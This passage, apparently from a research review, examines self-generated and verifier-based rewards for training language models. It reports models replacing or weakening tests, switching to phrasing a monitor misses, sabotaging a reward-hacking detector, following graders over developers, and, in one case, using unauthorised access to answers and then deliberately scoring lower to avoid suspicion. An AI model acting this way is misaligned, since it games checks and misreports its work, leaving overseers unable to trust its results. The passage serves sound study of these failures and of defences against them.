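On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the measured alignment was about 0.02 for the correct changes on questions where the vote was right. For the errors it was below 0.001, about the same as for a random reward. Wilson and colleagues also compared rewards on the same responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the table, 1 means that a reward's expected update points in the same direction as the update from true answers, and −1 means the opposite direction. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

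| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Direction of update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True scores, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True scores, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True scores, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | (not a right-or-wrong score) | 0.90 |
| A learned reward model | (not a right-or-wrong score) | 0.98 |

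The second and third rows contain the same number of errors, but the errors in the third row all favour short responses. Confidence rewards have a milder version of this fault, since for every question they give higher scores to the same kind of response.

The majority-vote result held at the start of training for five Qwen and Llama models. It also helps explain how voting can correct a wrong majority. Of 66 hard test problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on other problems, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

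These results are consistent with the collapse. The training runs lasted about 20 steps and used a single model from the Qwen family, which can improve even from rewards unrelated to correctness. The errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned, so they built up faster than independent errors would. Over hundreds of steps, a small shared error could become a large one. Batch size may also matter. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step, while Shafayat and colleagues used 16. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate at around 40 to 50 questions.

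A model's wrong answers can agree with one another from the start if they have a common cause. A model that assumes every capital is its country's largest city will vote for Sydney as the capital of Australia and Toronto as the capital of Canada. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on such widely shared misconceptions, though they did not test any.

### Which models benefit

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested longer training on several models and subjects. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Training on self-certainty ended in collapse in every setting.

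A model's success depended on whether, before reinforcement learning began, its reasoning supported its answers. An AI judge checked this in responses with correct answers. Llama models often reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through steps that did not justify it. They reached the maximum training reward sooner than Qwen models but improved less on new problems, which suggests that they were memorising.

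To test the explanation, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems. Some copies learned from full reasoning traces and others only from the final solutions. Majority voting then produced substantial gains only in the copies trained on reasoning. The gains were larger if the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. A developer can therefore prepare a model to benefit from voting, but needs reasoning traces with verified answers to do so.

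These results can be consistent with the finding that votes point Llama's first update in the right direction, because a good first update does not guarantee good updates hundreds of steps later. Training on votes can also work for Llama. Zhang and colleagues used majority voting to raise the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, from 39.2 to 46.8 percent on a standard mathematics test, almost the same as with true answers. When they trained it on DAPO's harder problems, it reached only 42.8 percent with majority voting, compared with 49.4 percent with true answers.

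### Delaying the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on different tests peaked at nearly the same step, so developers can use a small set of labelled problems to decide when to stop. One percent of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, was enough. The loop would still count as closed if developers added these labels before it started. But the labels would only show when agreement had stopped working as a signal, and the model would need another signal to improve further.

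Another option is to train only on easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO where the model's answers agreed most, which can be selected without labels. They saw no collapse in three passes through the data, and results on the test problems were similar to those from training on all of DAPO with true answers. They also tried the third that the starting model most often solved correctly, which does require labels. The average reward on those problems soon levelled off at about 0.9, leaving little disagreement to learn from.

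This creates a conflict for systems that write their own questions. R-Zero, one such system described by He and colleagues, rewards a question-writing model for problems on which the solver is about 50 percent confident. These problems leave the most room for learning, but if the solver is split between only two answers, the vote is no better than a coin toss.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make it harder for a model to earn reward merely by making its answers agree. In one version of their method, Co-rewarding, a larger Qwen model rephrases each question. The majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. In another version, a "teacher", a copy that slowly tracks the model as it trains, supplies the answers for the majority vote. The table shows accuracy on the same mathematics test for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 72.4 percent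 before this training.

| Source of the labels | Trained on MATH | Trained on DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Slow-moving teacher | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Both | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 86.6 |

Rephrasing did not prevent collapse on DAPO. A model that answers 0 to everything will also answer 0 to the rephrased question, so its answers still agree. The teacher was more stable because it lags behind the policy. At first it moves 1 percent of the way towards the policy at each step, but by the end of training it moves only 0.01 percent. At that final rate, it would take about 6,900 steps to cover half the distance. The runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so they do not show what happens once the teacher catches up.

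Freezing the labels completely would stop the teacher from drifting, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Shafayat and colleagues found that votes from the starting model gave stable training and similar accuracy. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they stopped updating the teacher. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them reproduced much less of the update that true answers would give. Freezing the labels seems to make training more stable but reduce learning somewhat.

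### Agreement across different questions

A vote compares answers to a single question. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, consider how well answers to different questions fit together. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

coherence = Σ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability the model assigns to an answer given the earlier questions and answers. If the model's probabilities are consistent, the order does not matter and the sum is the log-probability of the whole set.

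Suppose we ask for both 17 × 24 and 408 ÷ 24. The model still gives 398 a total probability of 60 percent on the first question, but that probability is split among pairs with different answers to the second. The pair 398 and 17 has a probability of 25 percent, and no other pair containing 398 has more. The pair 408 and 17 has a probability of 38 percent because each answer supports the other. A vote on the first question would choose 398, but the most coherent pair contains 408.

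Checking every combination of answers would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. Qiu and colleagues show that an idealised form of debate is the same procedure with two positions in place of many questions.

The main theorem concerns learning from a few labelled examples while favouring coherent answers. The guaranteed worst-case accuracy is highest when the probabilities come from the model closest to the process that produced the true answers. In practice, that is usually a well-pretrained model, so the missing supervision comes from pretraining. The theorem only identifies the best lower bound on accuracy, so another method could do better on typical problems. The claim that maximising coherence alone gives equivalent results is a conjecture.

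The experiments are small. Qiu and colleagues applied the algorithm to sets of 100 grade-school math problems using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, without changing its parameters. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent, but picking the best of many noisy rounds inflates that figure. The researchers had to draw half of the answers from the model's original distribution to keep them from settling on a coherent but wrong set. On new problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent.

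### Existing ability and new knowledge

A voting loop draws only on the starting model, the questions and random sampling, so it cannot supply a fact that the model has no way to work out, such as the winner of an election held after its training data ends. It can still produce correct answers that the model did not give before, as the 408 example shows, because a model may have the parts of a solution without reliably combining them.

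Most of the measured gain comes from models giving their preferred answer more reliably. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

In 20-step runs by Wilson and colleagues, majority-vote training raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points gained by training with true answers. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers, which is closer to what the model could already do with repeated attempts, rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, compared with 84.5 percent after training with true answers. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give in one try the answer it would previously have reached by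 vote.

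## Do machine-checked rewards escape exploitation?

If a model usually answers 17 × 24 with 398, voting among its own answers will not correct the error, but a program that does the multiplication will. Verifiers score outputs by fixed rules, so a confident tone or an extra paragraph doesn't raise the score. This removes many weaknesses of reward models and AI judges. But models trained against verifiers still exploit them, usually by passing a check that leaves out something its builders cared about.

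### How a verifier produces a reward

Most verifiers are answer matchers, test suites or proof checkers. An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the rest of the training is ordinary reinforcement learning.

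All of these checks can run without people once installed, although people usually write the answer keys and tests. With them, reinforcement learning does not have to rely only on subjective preference labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Like a majority vote, an answer matcher ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets full reward. It can also reject correct answers. A program that compares text character by character will mark 1/2 wrong if the key contains 0.5. A proof checker is much stricter because it examines every step.

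The Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train R1-Zero, the first model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One reward was for correct answers and the other for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek used no neural reward model at this stage because it had found that such models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training.

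DeepSeek later used reward models to make R1 more helpful and harmless on general requests that no rule could score. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy during such training does not prove that the model learned from the checks. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. The table shows how much each reward improved the model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems.

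| Reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matches the majority vote | 27.1 |
| Matches a deliberately wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Has the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward should have no effect on average because its updates cancel out, as they do when a model trains on its own unfiltered text. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping slightly biases training towards whatever the model already tends to do.

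Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and it solves more problems when it reasons this way. Training raised the share of responses with such code from 65 percent to more than 90 percent, even when the rewards were uninformative. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful behavior, often gained little or nothing from the same rewards.

The random reward produced 74 percent of the gain from true answers. If a study trains only this Qwen model and compares only its accuracy before and after, an improvement attributed to a new reward could therefore be one that almost any reward would have produced. Comparing several rewards on the same model, especially if one is random, gives better evidence, as does repeating the experiment on another family of models.

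### A closed system that proves theorems

Schaul illustrates a closed system with a hypothetical agent that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The observer asks only whether the agent has found a proof. The system contains a proof checker such as Lean and a fixed collection of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns +1 for each verified new proof of a statement in this collection. It can also write its own lemmas, or intermediate results, and store them in a second collection that starts empty.

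Stored lemmas can make a very long search manageable. Suppose a theorem needs ten separate insights, and the agent finds each one on a tenth of its attempts. It would need about ten billion attempts to find all ten at once. If it can prove each insight as a lemma and keep it, it needs about ten attempts per lemma, or 100 in total. This assumes that the agent knows which lemmas to aim for, which is often the hardest part. Schaul suggests that it may learn over time to break theorems down and to write more reusable lemmas. In Schaul's scenario, the agent's stock of verified results eventually includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

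The design also avoids an obvious exploit. The agent gets no reward for lemmas by themselves, so it can't collect rewards by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on. But the builders would still have to decide what counts as a new proof. If renaming a variable were enough, the agent could earn unlimited rewards from one theorem, because every copy would be a valid proof and Lean would accept it.

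Schaul acknowledges that this example is unrepresentative, because mathematics with a proof checker sidesteps most of the problem of feedback.

### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

Two years after Schaul's paper, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026, after working on it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files.

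The search for the proof drew on human guidance and new mathematics from outside. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then increasingly took the lead, for example by proposing how many times the argument needed to repeat a certain construction. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced.

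*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a contrast that *Quanta Magazine* drew between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work and 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of those results came from a single prompt, so they are closer to an unaided search, although people still wrote the prompts.

The checking was much closer to Schaul's example. People had written the formal statement of the hypothesis and the rules of Lean beforehand. A program could then check whether the proof was valid, so the people running it did not have to judge the argument. Just reading the code at one line per second would take a person more than two years of full-time work, but volunteers had certified it by the day after its release.

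The case is therefore strong evidence that a machine check can keep working on output that no person could review. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because Alpöge describes a collaboration between a mathematician and a model, whereas Schaul's agent trains on the rewards from its own proofs.

A proof checker also doesn't measure clarity. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. A reward for valid proofs would give both versions the same score.

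Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable guide with the help of several AI models. The 265-page draft of November 22 reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. If mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true as well as know that it is, a valid proof is a proxy for part of what they want.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

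A proof checker can verify that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its writer intended. For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalises it as "every even number above 2 equals p + q, where q is prime if p is prime". This is trivially true, because p can be 1, which is not prime, and then q doesn't have to be prime either. A checker would correctly accept a one-line proof of this statement, but that proof has no bearing on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

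In a self-improvement loop where the model both translates problems into formal statements and proves them, mistranslations that are easy to prove would earn more rewards than faithful translations of hard problems. Training would therefore favour the mistranslations, even if the checker never made an error.

The Riemann proof was well protected against this. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file that depended only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

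A prover can also cheat by adding an assumption. In the extreme case, it could take the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then derive it in one step. Rubinstein checked for this by scanning all the source files and listing every axiom the main theorems depend on. There were only three, all standard in Lean.

### Faults in the checker itself

A checker can also have a bug that lets it accept an invalid proof. Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel, so a bug there could cast doubt on every proof it has accepted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in the number of bugs found in the kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them.

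Some people worried that a model asked for a difficult proof might look for such a bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly asked. This is reassuring about present behaviour, but training that rewarded accepted proofs would also reward a successful exploit.

The usual protection against bugs in a proof checker is to check each Lean proof with several programs written by different people. An invalid proof would then pass only if it exploited a bug in every one of them. This works better than an ensemble of reward models, whose members tend to share mistakes. But all the checkers implement Lean's logic, so they would share any flaw in the logic itself.

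Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The guarantee is relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so it does not depend on Lean's logic being sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof with Lean's own kernel, several independent programs, and two verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron. They ran these checks on an inert copy of the proof, so hidden code in the source files could not interfere.

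With this much protection, a faulty checker is now a small risk in formal mathematics, and an error in the formal statement is a larger one. Most programming tasks have neither a vetted formal statement nor a proof checker, so developers rely on tests instead.

### Tests that bad programs can pass

A test suite checks a program on only some of its possible inputs. Suppose a suite for a multiplication function checks that 17 × 24 gives 408 and that 89 × 97 gives 8,633. A program that stores these two answers and returns 0 for everything else passes both tests. Programmers call this special-casing. Adding more tests doesn't rule it out if the model can see them, because the model can write a program that stores those answers too.

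Tests also miss ordinary bugs. If a program fails on 1 percent of inputs, a suite of 20 random inputs has an 82 percent chance of missing the bug. When that happens, reinforcement learning rewards the faulty program as highly as a correct one.

The problem is worse when the model can change the tests. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* using Countdown, a game in which the player has to reach a target using each of the given numbers once. With 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 25, a correct solution is 5 × (2 + 3). The model receives a solution template and a test function, and has to return both. It earns full reward if its solution passes the test function it returned.

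This verifier runs without error every time, but it is not grounded, because the model's output can change how it is scored. The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule about using each number once (which would permit 5 × 5), or changing the problem to an easier one and solving that.

Ward and colleagues began with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned to cheat occasionally, on 4.7 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on most attempts by replacing the test. In two of three runs, training collapsed and the model became much worse at the real game than at the start.

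They then added a monitor that caught every replaced test but no other cheating, and they penalised the attempts it flagged. The model completely stopped replacing the test. But it learned to remove the rule about reusing numbers, and did so on about 26 percent of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the monitor's reports would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

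A simpler experiment with a 135-million-parameter model shows why this happens. The model answered easy questions, such as the colour of a banana, and earned 1 point for a correct answer. A deliberate flaw in the reward added 0.1 for using an intensifier such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor could detect "actually" but not "indeed". With a penalty of 0.2 for flagged answers, "A banana is actually yellow" would earn 0.9, "A banana is yellow" 1.0, and "A banana is indeed yellow" 1.1. The penalty made undetected cheating the best strategy, and the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

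These environments had deliberate flaws, but reward hacking also happens outside experiments. Ward and colleagues note that developers have reported it in their own recent leading models, and that some of these hacks have caused real-world incidents.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

An experiment at Anthropic, described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), suggests that learning to cheat on programming tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere. The researchers first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on such tests. One trick was to make a program exit early with the code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

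The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave worse on evaluations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on some agentic tasks.

One simple remedy, tested by MacDiarmid and colleagues, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. This suggests that much of the harm came from what the model learned by cheating. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn to disregard people's wishes in general, which it would have no reason to learn if cheating were allowed.

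The researchers taught the model the tricks beforehand and chose tasks where the tricks would work. The experiment therefore shows that cheating can spread into worse behaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training.

### Models that aim at the grader

Training against verifiers might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

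Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what a model believed about them. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Any difference in the copies' behaviour shows how strongly the model follows the grader. The researchers used fine-tuning because a capable model might not believe the same information in a prompt, or might recognise a test.

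They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one programming task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
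|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behavior little, but the opposite belief made it honest almost every time. Its honesty depended mainly on what it expected the grader to reward.

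The trend also appeared in 14 coding evaluations of harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. As training continued, the model more often chose the grader's preference over those of users and developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. The strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

Explicit training in reward hacking had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. The documents shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This fits Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat also changes a model's behaviour in other ways.

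None of the o3 versions was a finished product, and safety training might have reduced the effect or hidden it. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts which answers a safety grader will score highly gets full reward, so training doesn't correct its reward-seeking.

The same difficulty arises in interpreting lower rates of cheating in newer models. If a model cheats less on an evaluation, users will probably see less cheating on similar tasks, which is a real improvement. But the result can't show whether the model now follows its developers' intentions or has become better at predicting that graders will penalise cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

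Some cheating may also go uncounted. In a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An evaluation that looked only for implausibly high scores would have missed this. A more informative test would look for cheating where the model has no reason to expect a grader, or would change the model's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

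### Confining what detected cheating teaches

Because penalties can teach a model to cheat undetected, Ward and colleagues tried leaving the reward unchanged and controlling which parameters learn from it. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the model's existing parameters and adds two small groups of new ones, called adapters. One adapter is meant to hold desirable behaviour and the other cheating.

Training then proceeds as follows.

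1. The model attempts the tasks with both adapters switched on, and a monitor flags the cheating it can detect.
2. Flagged attempts update only the cheating adapter, at twice the usual strength.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters.
4. In parallel, the model trains with only the desirable adapter on a separate set of tasks where cheating is impossible.
5. After training, the developer deletes the cheating adapter.

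In the banana example, "actually" and "indeed" both earn 1.1 under this method, so the model gains nothing by switching to the word the monitor misses. The monitor's mistakes matter less because its outputs are never used to compute the reward.

On the Countdown task, the model with both adapters replaced the test on up to 38 percent of attempts. After the researchers deleted the cheating adapter, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, including the two kinds that the monitor could not detect. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training, which matched the best alternative methods. When the researchers trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time. The improvement therefore comes from separating the updates, not just from removing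 parameters.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, as Anthropic had done, reduced cheating on this task but did not eliminate it. This method did as well as GRAFT in a variant where only half the prompts allowed cheating. It also needs no monitor during training, so it may be more practical in some cases.

Ward and colleagues also adapted GRAFT to fine-tuning on stored examples. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on records of stronger models doing programming work, some of which contained cheating. The resulting model never cheated, even when given prompts designed to provoke cheating, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered records.

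Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) caution in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments used only small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement-learning tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the Countdown monitor always caught one kind of cheating. A real monitor would probably catch some of each kind and flag some honest work, and the flagged honest work would not train the desirable adapter.

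GRAFT also depends on a set of related tasks that the model cannot cheat on. For Countdown, the researchers used programming problems from LeetCode. In the six small environments that included the banana questions, they had no such tasks and instead penalised flagged cheating when only the desirable adapter was on. If the monitor recognises no form of the cheating, every attempt updates both adapters, so deleting one may leave the cheating in the other.

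## Can checkable feedback correct feedback that cannot be checked?

A program can confirm that 17 × 24 is 408, but not that a letter of condolence is kind or that medical advice suits the patient. Much of what people ask models to do is similarly hard for a program to check. Developers mostly use AI judges to grade such work, and they have tried several ways to tie the judges' scores to something the model being trained cannot influence.

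### Marking against a checklist

With a rubric, a judge can mark an answer one criterion at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each training question, usually based on a reference answer. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. For the question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a rubric with their weights might look like this:

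- Warns of serious bleeding (essential, 1.0)
- Avoids calling an occasional dose safe (pitfall, 0.9)
- Tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first (important, 0.7)
- Names another painkiller to ask about (optional, 0.3)

An answer that meets the first three earns 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. The forum reply that it should be fine earns nothing.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

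| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the model's answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This generally worked better than marking each criterion and adding up the weights, so the rubric seems to help mainly by telling the judge what to look for.

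A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and basing the rubric on a reference answer added another four points. Some of the improvement therefore comes from knowledge already recorded in the reference answers. A loop that generates new questions would have no reference answers for them.

GPT-4o mini was the judge in training and also graded the main medical evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit it could have scored higher on both. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, largely avoids this problem. Training with rubrics beat training with plain judge scores on it by about 7 percent in relative terms.

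A rubric can also leave out something important. An answer could meet all four criteria above and then tell the user to stop taking warfarin, which could lead to a dangerous blood clot. It would still earn full reward, even if the judge applied every criterion correctly.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare a medical model before and after rubric training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged quality without it. The verdict therefore changed with the rubric on at least 64 percent of prompts. Using a stronger judge during training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

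*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for hacking during training. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers to questions unlike those in training. A widening gap between their scores is the warning sign, because the gap would stay constant if one judge were always harsher by the same amount. The comparison would catch a training judge that had become too generous, but because both judges use the same criteria, it could easily miss the advice to stop taking warfarin.

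### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used checkable tasks to train the judge. Its model Kimi K2 grades its own answers to open-ended requests, and the company keeps updating the grader using the model's results on tasks with verifiers (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tunes K2 on a mixture of preference data so that it can act as a critic.
2. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt.
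3. The critic compares the answers in pairs, using a set of rubrics, and ranks them. The ranking supplies the reward.
4. K2 also attempts tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and programming problems, and Moonshot uses these attempts to update the critic.
5. The updated critic grades the next open-ended answers.

For example, if K2 writes two programs and only one passes the tests, the critic can learn to rank that one higher. The hope is that this makes it better at noticing errors in general, including errors in a research report that no program can check. The critic also learns from the current policy's answers, so its judgments should go out of date more slowly than a frozen judge's. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers should test a scorer's reliability on the current policy's answers.

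Some of K2's rubrics describe good conversation, such as answering clearly and without flattery. Two rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. One bans opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and the other bans explaining why the answer is good. The second ban targets the kind of self-praise that fooled the judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

These rules also penalise phrases like "I might be wrong", and Moonshot warns that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. Updates from checkable tasks seem unlikely to correct this, because a mathematics problem has a definite answer and a model loses little by stating it flatly.

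In July 2025, K2 was the top open model on LMSYS Arena and fifth overall, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users. It also won 85.0 percent of comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge. The Arena-Hard result is weaker evidence, because the cheating policy that Liu and colleagues trained won about 90 percent of its comparisons there. All these K2 results are for the finished model, so they don't show how much the critic's updates contributed.

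*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single kind of task. A reward model scores the evidence that a policy extracts from a long text. The training procedure keeps the examples whose scores fit the outcome and fine-tunes the reward model on them. The reward model's task is easier than in K2's design because the outcome it learns from comes from the same problem as the evidence it scores.

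### Rewards that are part rule and part judge

A developer can also put a rule directly into the reward. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a model to imitate software environments, for example by predicting what a terminal will display after a command. An AI judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five aspects of quality, because requiring an exact match with the real output would be too strict when details such as timestamps can't be predicted. The team multiplied the average by five to get a score from 5 to 25. For some tasks, a program also checked the prediction and gave it either 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's and program's scores in a ratio of nine to one.

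The model learned to insert praise for itself into its predictions, such as a statement that the operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. The Qwen Team credits the rule-based part with countering this, since praise cannot change its result. But if the ratio is a simple weighting, passing the check adds only 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points, while raising the judge's score by one point on three of the five aspects adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A model that used praise to raise its score by those three points would then gain more than it lost by failing the check.

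The team also told the judge to grade predictable content by exact match, so that self-praise there earned no credit, and removed the model's reasoning before passing the prediction to the judge. These two measures probably account for much of the effect.

Giving the rule-based check a larger share of the reward helps, but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 24 and explain its method. Half the reward comes from a program that checks the answer and half from a judge that reads the explanation.

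| Response | Rule | Judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408, plain explanation | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 408, same explanation with self-praise | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 398, plain explanation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 398, same explanation with self-praise | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

A wrong answer can receive a reward of at most 0.5, so training still favors getting the sum right. But self-praise raises the reward whether or not the answer is correct.

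The rule can also have no effect when training compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails the check, the rule adds the same amount to each, so only the judge's half separates them, and training reinforces whichever wrong answer the judge scores highest. On a problem that the model solves once in 100 tries, all eight attempts in a group fail 92 percent of the time. The rule also has no effect on easy problems that every attempt solves.

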